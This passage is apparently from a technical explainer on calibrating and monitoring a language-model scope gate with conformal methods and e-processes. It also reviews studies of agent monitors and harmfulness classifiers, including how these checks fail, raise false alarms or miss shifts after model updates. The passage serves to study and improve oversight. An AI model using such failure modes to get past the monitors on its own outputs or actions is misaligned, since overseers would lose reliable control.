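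The damage depends on how high the true rate is. At 7%, the expected factor for a valid request is more than 1, but raising the evidence to a suitable power makes it exactly 1. With the default settings that power is 0.74, so the limit becomes 1/100^0.74, or about 3.3%. At 8.6%, the true rate Li and colleagues measured on CLINC150 banking, the limit would be about 8%.

Averaged over all possible calibration sets, the limit stays close to 1% with p₁ = 0.30, because sets that lower it offset those that raise it. With p₁ = 0.10, the limit averages about 5%, and roughly one calibration set in 70 would put the true rate above the 7.4% break-even point. Valid traffic alone would then be certain to produce a certificate eventually. The default p₁ avoids most of this problem, but it is insensitive to moderate misuse.

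Bates and colleagues proved that a related test, Fisher's method, can raise far too many false alarms. It combines the p-values of many requests to test whether any are outliers. When all the p-values come from one calibration set, any two of them are correlated, by about 0.2% with 500 calibration requests, and the effect adds up over a long stream. With large samples and three times as many test requests as calibration requests, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. As the stream grows relative to the calibration set, the rate approaches 50%.

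Kuang and Xia found the exact form of this dependence. For a gate that uses the 25th highest of 500 calibration scores, the probability that valid request number t is rejected, given the decisions so far, is

(25 + rejections so far) / (500 + t)

The probability of rejecting the first valid request is 25/501, or 4.99%. If the gate has rejected 10 of the first 100 valid requests, the probability for the next one rises to 35/601, or 5.8%, because the earlier rejections are evidence that the threshold is too low. Valid traffic can therefore violate SCOPE's null even when the calibration was done correctly.

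### Correcting the baseline

One fix is to replace the 5.2% with an upper confidence limit on the gate's true rate. With 500 calibration requests, 99% of calibration sets give a true rate below 7.5%. With 7.5% as the baseline, the factors become 4.0 for a rejection and 0.757 for an acceptance. Three rejections in a row now multiply to only 64, so a certificate requires four.

The limit fails for 1% of calibration sets (δ), and the test has a further 1% chance of a false certificate (α), so the total chance of error is at most α + δ, or 2%. An operator who wants 1% in total can allow 0.5% for each. The baseline then rises to 7.8% and the threshold to 200, but four rejections in a row are still enough to reach it.

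In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) use the same approach to monitor a model's error rate. They calculate an upper limit on the error rate before deployment and a running lower limit on the rate since, and raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one, optionally by a set margin. A margin is also sensible for a gate, since few operators would act on a rise from 5% to 5.5%.

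The other way to correct the baseline is to use Kuang and Xia's formula directly, updating b before each request. This needs only a running count of rejections. Three rejections in a row then bring the evidence to 195, so the test reacts to obvious misuse as quickly as SCOPE's. If the requests are independent, the chance of a false certificate is at most α, averaged over calibration sets.

The corrections differ more when misuse is moderate. For the service with a 13.9% rejection rate and p₁ = 0.15, a certificate takes about 90 requests with SCOPE's baseline, somewhat over 100 with the updated baseline and about 200 with the confidence limit. The updated baseline is the better default. The confidence limit suits an operator who wants a guarantee that holds, with stated confidence, for the specific gate in use and who can accept slower detection.

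The updated baseline rises with every rejection, including correct ones, so each further rejection adds less evidence. After 500 requests at a 13.9% rejection rate, the baseline has reached 9.5%. This problem can't be avoided entirely. Kuang and Xia prove that a fixed number of calibration requests limits the power of any test that makes no assumptions about the distribution of scores. A calibration set of 500 requests gives the gate's normal rejection rate to within about one percentage point at best. However long the stream is, distinguishing a small change in traffic from an unlucky threshold would require more calibration data.

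### Updating the reference set

Conformal test martingales instead solve the dependence problem by ranking each new score among all the scores so far, including those from the stream, and breaking ties at random (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021, *Retrain or not retrain*). If all the requests are exchangeable, the resulting p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Betting against this pattern gives a valid e-process with no correction for calibration error.

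The bet can be as simple as SCOPE's. A p-value is at most 0.05 with probability exactly 5%, so with p₁ = 0.30 the factor is 0.30/0.05 = 6 when the p-value is at most 0.05 and 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.737 otherwise. The operator would keep the gate's threshold fixed and use the updated ranks only for the test.

Vovk and colleagues use a gentler bet. They start with a third of the money bet on small p-values, a third bet on large ones and a third not bet, and move a little between the three at every step. No single request can multiply the money by more than 1.5, so even if every request were as extreme as possible, the money would take about 15 requests to reach 100. But the bet uses the whole rank, so it can detect a general rise in scores that never reaches the gate's threshold.

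They tried it on a model that was trained to predict the quality of white wines and then received red ones. With a threshold of 100, the median delay before an alarm was 29 wines for a score based on distance from the training data. For scores based on the size and direction of the model's errors, the median delay was between 55 and 156 wines.

In some runs the evidence later stopped growing, because the red wines had entered the reference set and begun to look normal. The same would happen with a gate. Suppose 500 valid requests are followed only by out-of-scope ones, which all score higher. The first few get very small p-values. By the hundredth, the reference set holds 600 scores, and a request must rank in the top 30 to get a p-value of 0.05 or less. The new request has about a 30% chance of doing so. By the five hundredth, the chance is 10%.

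*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a variant that avoids this by keeping the reference set fixed and subtracting a penalty for the uncertainty in that set. Kuang and Xia compared this variant with a version of their test that bets on the whole rank. Their version reached 80% detection sooner in every simulated setting they took from the earlier work on the variant.

A long run of valid requests also weakens any of these tests. With SCOPE's default settings and a 5% rejection rate, 100 valid requests typically reduce the evidence to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. It would then take 15 rejections in a row to reach a threshold of 100, instead of three. Vovk and colleagues recommend comparing the current evidence with its lowest earlier value, a method known as CUSUM. This guarantees that the average wait for a false alarm is at least as many requests as the threshold, but it no longer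 limits the chance of ever raising one. A busy service would therefore need a threshold far above 100, though even 100,000 would take only seven rejections in a row to reach.

### What a certificate says about a single request

A certificate is evidence that the gate rejects a stream too often, but it doesn't identify which requests are out of scope. In the service with a 13.9% rejection rate, about a third of the rejected requests are valid, and a certificate doesn't change that proportion. The operator shouldn't lower the threshold for everyone or block a user based on a certificate alone.

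A stream may get a certificate without any misuse. With Mahalanobis distance, every stream on P5 got one, although the requests were ordinary banking questions in new words. A bank that saw this result would need to read a sample of the rejected messages to tell whether the problem was with its customers or its probe.

The lack of a certificate is even weaker evidence that traffic is clean. On P4, 99% of the linear probe's streams got no certificate, even though every request in them was out of scope.

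### Evidence about agents and answers

Other researchers have used e-processes to decide when to stop a model's work or release its answers. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps. A separate model scores each step, and E-valuator estimates how much more likely the scores so far are for a run that will fail than for one that will succeed. It stops the run when this ratio gets high enough.

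Ville's inequality would supply the threshold if the ratio were exact. But E-valuator has to estimate the ratio from data, and estimation errors can invalidate the inequality's guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore record the highest ratio in each of a set of successful runs and take the threshold from the upper end of these values. The chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded is then at most α + δ, as with the confidence limit for SCOPE's baseline.

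On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, E-valuator stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones, with the allowed false-alarm rate set at 40%. With a threshold based on Ville's inequality, it stopped 84% of failing runs and 41% of successful ones, the latter slightly over the limit. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping early kept 86% of the original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens, a small reduction.

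E-valuator's benefits may not justify its added complexity. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a single calibrated threshold on the raw scores was competitive with E-valuator and raised alarms earlier. The version of E-valuator based on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limit at two settings for one of the two models tested on mathematics.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses e-processes to decide which answers to release. Its example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check for errors such as a wrong dose. The method runs a separate e-process for each of 15 thresholds on the model's confidence. Evidence for a threshold grows when answers above it pass the check more often than the contract requires, so it works in the opposite direction from SCOPE's. The system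 releases nothing until at least one threshold has enough evidence, and then it releases answers that meet the most permissive threshold that qualifies.

This limits the failure rate among released answers at every point in the stream, apart from a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. The proof assumes, among other things, that higher confidence never means a higher failure rate and that the safe thresholds don't shift much over time. In tests on 480 streams from eight benchmarks, plus others with deliberately shifted data, the method was the only one of ten that stayed within its limit without withholding every answer.

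A scope gate couldn't use this method as it stands, because it needs a verdict on whether each answer was acceptable, while SCOPE's test needs only the gate's own decisions. A company that paid reviewers to label a steady sample of accepted requests could run a similar e-process on those labels to test directly whether too many out-of-scope requests were getting through.

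## Keeping the gate valid when traffic changes

A gate that met its 5% target in March may reject 9% of valid requests by December, even with the same probe and threshold. Both the bound on false rejections and the limit on false certificates depend on live in-scope requests staying exchangeable with the calibration set. Li and colleagues tested SCOPE only on stored requests in shuffled order. They acknowledge that real traffic may drift, adapt to the gate or depend on how the service routed earlier requests. Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models in general, because users adapt to earlier answers and companies update their models.

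### How live traffic departs from the calibration set

When a bank launches a travel card, customers ask valid questions unlike any in the calibration set. If these make up 10% of valid traffic and the gate rejects 40% of them, the overall false-rejection rate rises from 5% to 8.5%. That breaks the bound on false rejections and can produce certificates without any misuse. The operator would find that the extra rejections began around the launch and mostly concern one subject. A new season can also raise the false-rejection rate by changing how often customers ask about familiar subjects. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in question answering, where conformal error rates exceeded their limit when calibration and test questions came from different academic disciplines, and sometimes even within one.

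Including several messages from one conversation mainly makes the running test less reliable. The average false-rejection rate may stay near 5%, but the rejections cluster because a customer who writes unusually tends to do so in every message. Three rejections in a row can be enough for a certificate, so a single valid customer could trigger a false one, and the 1% limit on false certificates may no longer hold. If clustering caused the certificate, it will usually disappear when the operator reruns the test with one message per conversation.

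Calibrating on one random message per conversation has a smaller drawback. It gives a conversation with twenty messages the same weight as a conversation with one, so if messages in long conversations score higher, the gate will reject more than 5% of all valid messages.

When users rephrase rejected requests, the gate's decisions change the traffic it receives. Suppose 1,000 customers each send a valid question, the gate rejects 50, all 50 customers try again once, and the gate rejects half of the new attempts. It has rejected 75 of 1,050 valid messages, or 7.1%, although its rate on first attempts is still 5%. Comparing first attempts with later ones would reveal this. Retries also make a measured limit on false acceptance less protective, because the limit applies to each message and a user can send several. If the gate accepts 6% of programming requests and each attempt is independent,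 someone who tries ten times has a 46% chance of having at least one accepted.

A new model version or system prompt changes the hidden states even if customers write as before. The probe and threshold were not fitted to the new vectors, so neither guarantee holds. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that model updates can silently invalidate safety classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, and argues for retraining them at every update. The rejection rate would probably rise or fall sharply on the day of the change. If scores fall, the gate may accept almost everything without SCOPE's test raising an alarm.

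This is the easiest of the four problems to catch in advance. The operator can run the stored calibration requests through the new version and compare the scores. At the speed Li and colleagues measured, this takes about five seconds for 500 requests. The scope labels are still correct, so the operator can refit the probe and recalibrate without labelling anything new.

### A monitor that raised an alarm in every run

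In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) measured how a conformal test martingale behaves on real data by using it to monitor systems that forecast quantities such as weather, electricity use and road traffic. Each system combined a fixed forecasting model with a small adapter that corrected the forecasts as new data arrived. In the main version, the martingale ranked each forecast error, scaled by its expected size, against the previous 250. It raised an alarm when the evidence of a change reached 20, the usual threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit.

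Three versions of the system ran on five datasets with no contamination added, using three forecasting models and three random seeds, for a total of 135 runs. If the errors had been exchangeable, about seven runs at most would be expected to raise an alarm. All 135 runs raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 times each.

Uncontaminated data can still drift, so some of these alarms may have been correct. Two controls help to separate the possible causes:

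- **Exchangeable synthetic scores.** Han and Qu fed independent random scores into the same ranking and betting code. At most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm in any condition, so the code alone doesn't explain the result.
- **Drift-free synthetic data.** They then ran the complete system, adapter included, on a regular pattern with independent noise. All 60 runs raised alarms, the first within 67 steps. The adapter's own adjustments were apparently enough to make its errors non-exchangeable, though the control doesn't identify which part of the system was responsible.

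Changing the detector didn't help. When Han and Qu replayed the recorded p-values through a CUSUM detector, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000.

The alarms did harm because the system responded to them automatically. Each one made the adapter change faster and partly reset its uncertainty estimates. During a brief period of large errors in the weather data, the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, so the system never stabilized. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was 12 times as high as without the monitor. With the other two, all six runs crossed the error limit at which Han and Qu stopped them. The partial reset alone was enough to cause this failure. When the system received the correct values 96 steps late instead of immediately, no run failed this way, but the errors were still larger than without the monitor.

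The 135 out of 135 result is weak evidence of how often a scope gate would raise false alarms. The forecasting data was strongly dependent because the correct values used at consecutive steps overlapped in 95 of 96 places, and the adapter kept changing while the monitor read its errors. A scope gate has a frozen probe, and messages from two customers are much less closely related than two consecutive temperature readings. Conversations and retries still create some dependence, and a gate that recalibrated itself after every alarm would create a feedback loop similar to the one between the adapter and the monitor.

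Han and Qu recommend testing the monitor exactly as deployed, on data where it should raise no alarms. For a gate, the operator can replay labelled in-scope requests in their original order and then in many random orders. Alarms that occur mainly in the original order suggest dependence or drift, while frequent alarms in every order suggest that the threshold is too low for this traffic.

### Detecting a change in the scores

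*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports evidence from a setting closer to language-model services. The study monitored four classifiers that score prompts for harmfulness. It compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). Unlike SCOPE's test, this comparison can detect score changes that never reach a rejection threshold.

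Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones, such as paraphrases or text mixing several languages. In 86.8% of 800 tests, the first alarm came after the change and a matching unchanged stream raised none. Every changed stream eventually raised an alarm, so the other tests failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from 24 to 94 prompts depending on the classifier and the kind of change.

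These changes were easy to detect because most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were not. A bank whose customers start asking about a travel card would see a much smaller shift in scores. In a simulation, the monitor detected changes 80% of the time only when changed prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. CUSUM reached the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts, but its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear because one run gave 100% and another 6.6%.

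Mixed traffic also raised the main monitor's false-alarm rate. When Leong tested one classifier on a harmless mixture that included chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on that mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%, so an operator should set the threshold on real traffic rather than on a clean test set.

### Reweighting the calibration set

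When only the mix of valid requests has changed, the operator can correct the threshold by reweighting the old calibration scores. Suppose the gate rejects 23% of valid travel questions and 3% of other valid questions. With travel at 10% of valid traffic, the overall rejection rate is 5%. If travel rises to 30% in summer, the rate becomes 9%. To match the summer mix, the operator can give each travel question in the calibration set a weight of 3 and every other question a weight of 7/9, then choose the threshold that leaves 5% of the total weight above it.

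Zhou and Cheng (2026) apply this idea to question answering in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*. They sort new questions into subjects automatically, then correct the count for each subject using sorting error rates measured on labelled data. The method assumes that the questions within each subject haven't changed, so it can handle a seasonal shift in how common each subject is, but not new kinds of questions brought in by a product launch.

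A more flexible version gives every calibration example its own weight. Leong trained a simple model to distinguish old examples from new ones by their internal vectors, and used its output to estimate how much more common each old example had become. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated old from new perfectly, and every calibration example got the same minimum weight. Equal weights correct almost nothing, and nothing in the output showed that the method had failed.

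Reducing the vectors to 32 dimensions fixed this for two of the classifiers on one kind of change. For Llama Guard, the share of prompts whose true label was in the method's set of plausible labels rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, against a target of 90%. With 128 dimensions, the weights became nearly equal again. A gate with 500 calibration requests and hidden states of 4,096 numbers could easily have the same problem, so nearly equal weights after an obvious change in traffic are a warning sign.

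Unlabelled live traffic poses a further problem for a scope gate because it contains out-of-scope requests. If out-of-scope programming requests become more common, the method gives more weight to the valid requests that most resemble them. These valid requests probably have high scores, so the threshold rises and the gate becomes more lenient just as misuse increases. The weights therefore have to come from new requests that someone has labelled as in scope.

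*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines reweighting with a martingale that tests whether the reweighting worked. When a second monitor, which tracks only the inputs, detects a change, the system starts reweighting the calibration scores. If the reweighted scores account for the new data, the martingale raises no alarm. An alarm from both monitors suggests that the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to correct, while an alarm from the martingale alone suggests that the correct answers for similar inputs have changed.

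On three datasets, WATCH detected harmful changes after 116 to 190 cases on average, compared with 537 to 803 for the sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. But its main martingale requires the correct answer for each case, and Prinster and colleagues leave language models and agents to future work. They also had to correct their theory, which now assumes that new data may depend on which values came before but not on their order. A customer who rephrases a request right after a rejection violates this assumption.

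### Adjusting the threshold after each label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid estimating how the traffic has changed. Their method adjusts the target error rate after each outcome. For a gate, the update after each labelled valid request would be

ε_next = ε_now + γ(ε − err)

where err is 1 if the gate rejected the request and 0 if it accepted it. The operator then sets the threshold from the calibration scores using ε_next. With a 5% target and Gibbs and Candès' step size of γ = 0.005, each false rejection lowers the working target by 0.475 percentage points and each correct acceptance raises it by 0.025. One false rejection therefore cancels 19 acceptances.

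The guarantee holds however traffic changes. After T labelled valid requests, the share of false rejections differs from 5% by at most 191/T. This bound is about 19 percentage points after 1,000 requests and falls to one point after about 19,100. It is a worst case. The method did much better in tests on stock-price volatility, staying close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the stream. A gate could reject 9% of valid requests in one month and 1% in the next and still meet the guarantee.

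The larger obstacle is that the basic method needs a label after every request. Treating each rejection as a mistake would not solve this, because the threshold would move until the gate rejected about 5% of all traffic, even if half the requests were for Python code.

Several later methods need fewer labels. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) and *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) handle labels that arrive only some of the time. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) requests labels for a smaller share of cases as the stream grows, about 10,000 in a stream of a million.

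None of these suits a gate that also runs SCOPE's test, because that test requires a fixed threshold. For most operators, recalibrating at set intervals is simpler and keeps both guarantees easy to interpret.

### Recalibrating on a random sample

The log of requests that the gate accepted is a convenient source of new calibration data, but it is biased because every request in it scored at or below the old threshold. If the old gate rejected 5% of valid requests and the operator recalibrates to the same target on the valid requests in the log, the new gate rejects everything the old gate would have rejected, plus about 5% of the valid requests the old gate would have accepted. Its false-rejection rate is about 9.75%. After ten such recalibrations, it would be 43%.

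Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study a related problem in document search, where a user can confirm the right document only if the system lists it. Their method approaches the best possible predictor despite the missing labels, but it assumes independent data from an unchanging source. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption. A gate's operator doesn't need either method, because reviewers can read rejected requests too.

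The sample should be random and independent of the gate's decisions:

1. Select each conversation with a fixed probability and take one random message from it, as for the first calibration set. As Leong notes, this may reduce dependence but doesn't guarantee exchangeability.
2. Have reviewers label the message using the written scope, without showing them the score or the decision.
3. Use the in-scope messages to measure the current false-rejection rate, then to set the next threshold.

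If 10% of traffic is out of scope, collecting 500 new in-scope requests for calibration takes about 556 labels, or 20 a day for four weeks. The new threshold reflects last month's traffic, so it will be wrong for a product that launches tomorrow. A shorter collection period would give more current data, but a threshold based on only 100 requests is unreliable. An operator who knows about a launch in advance can collect extra labels in the first few days after it.

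### What to do after an alarm

The operator should keep the threshold fixed until the cause is clear, because an automatic change could make things worse, as it did in Han and Qu's tests. Xie notes that the old guarantees may have to be suspended in the meantime, and lists human review and a fallback system among the possible responses. A bank could temporarily send rejected requests to a larger model or a member of staff.

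The first step is to rerun the stored calibration requests through the live system. If their scores have changed, the cause is technical. If the scores are unchanged, the next step is to label about 100 recently rejected requests, with at most one from each conversation.

Suppose 5% of a bank's traffic is normally out of scope, and the gate rejects 94% of that traffic and 5% of valid requests. It then rejects 9.5% of all requests, and about half of those are valid. One week the rejection rate rises to 13.9%. If the share of out-of-scope traffic has doubled, 32% of the rejected requests will be valid. If the false-rejection rate has risen to 9.7% instead, 66% will be valid. A sample of 100 rejected requests has a margin of error of about nine points, enough to tell these cases apart. A result near 50% would suggest a mixture of both causes.

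Too many false rejections can result from changed traffic or from an unlucky calibration set. With 500 calibration requests, bad luck could explain a true rate of 7%, but 9.7% is far too high for bad luck to explain. In doubtful cases, the operator can label requests from the first weeks after calibration. An unlucky threshold will have rejected too many valid requests from the start, whereas a change in traffic increases false rejections later, often mainly for one subject or group.

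| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stored requests get different scores | New model, prompt or software | Refit the probe and recalibrate |
| A smaller share of rejected requests is valid | More out-of-scope traffic | Keep the threshold and look for the source |
| Too many false rejections from the start | Unlucky calibration set | Recalibrate on more requests |
| Too many false rejections since a certain date | Changed in-scope traffic | Recalibrate on a fresh sample |
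| Reviewers disagree about what is in scope | Unclear or outdated scope | Rewrite the scope, relabel, refit and recalibrate |

Recalibrating for changed traffic usually raises the threshold, so the operator should check how many known out-of-scope requests the new gate still catches. If detection has dropped from 94% to 70%, for example, the operator needs to refit the probe with examples of the new valid requests, then calibrate it on a separate set of those requests.

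After any of these changes to the gate, the running test starts again from 1, and each restart brings another chance of a false certificate. With monthly restarts at a 1% limit, the chance of at least one false certificate could reach 12% over a year. To keep the yearly chance at 1%, the operator can divide the limit for each test by 12, which raises the threshold from 100 to 1,200. With the default settings, a certificate then takes at least five rejections in a row instead of three.
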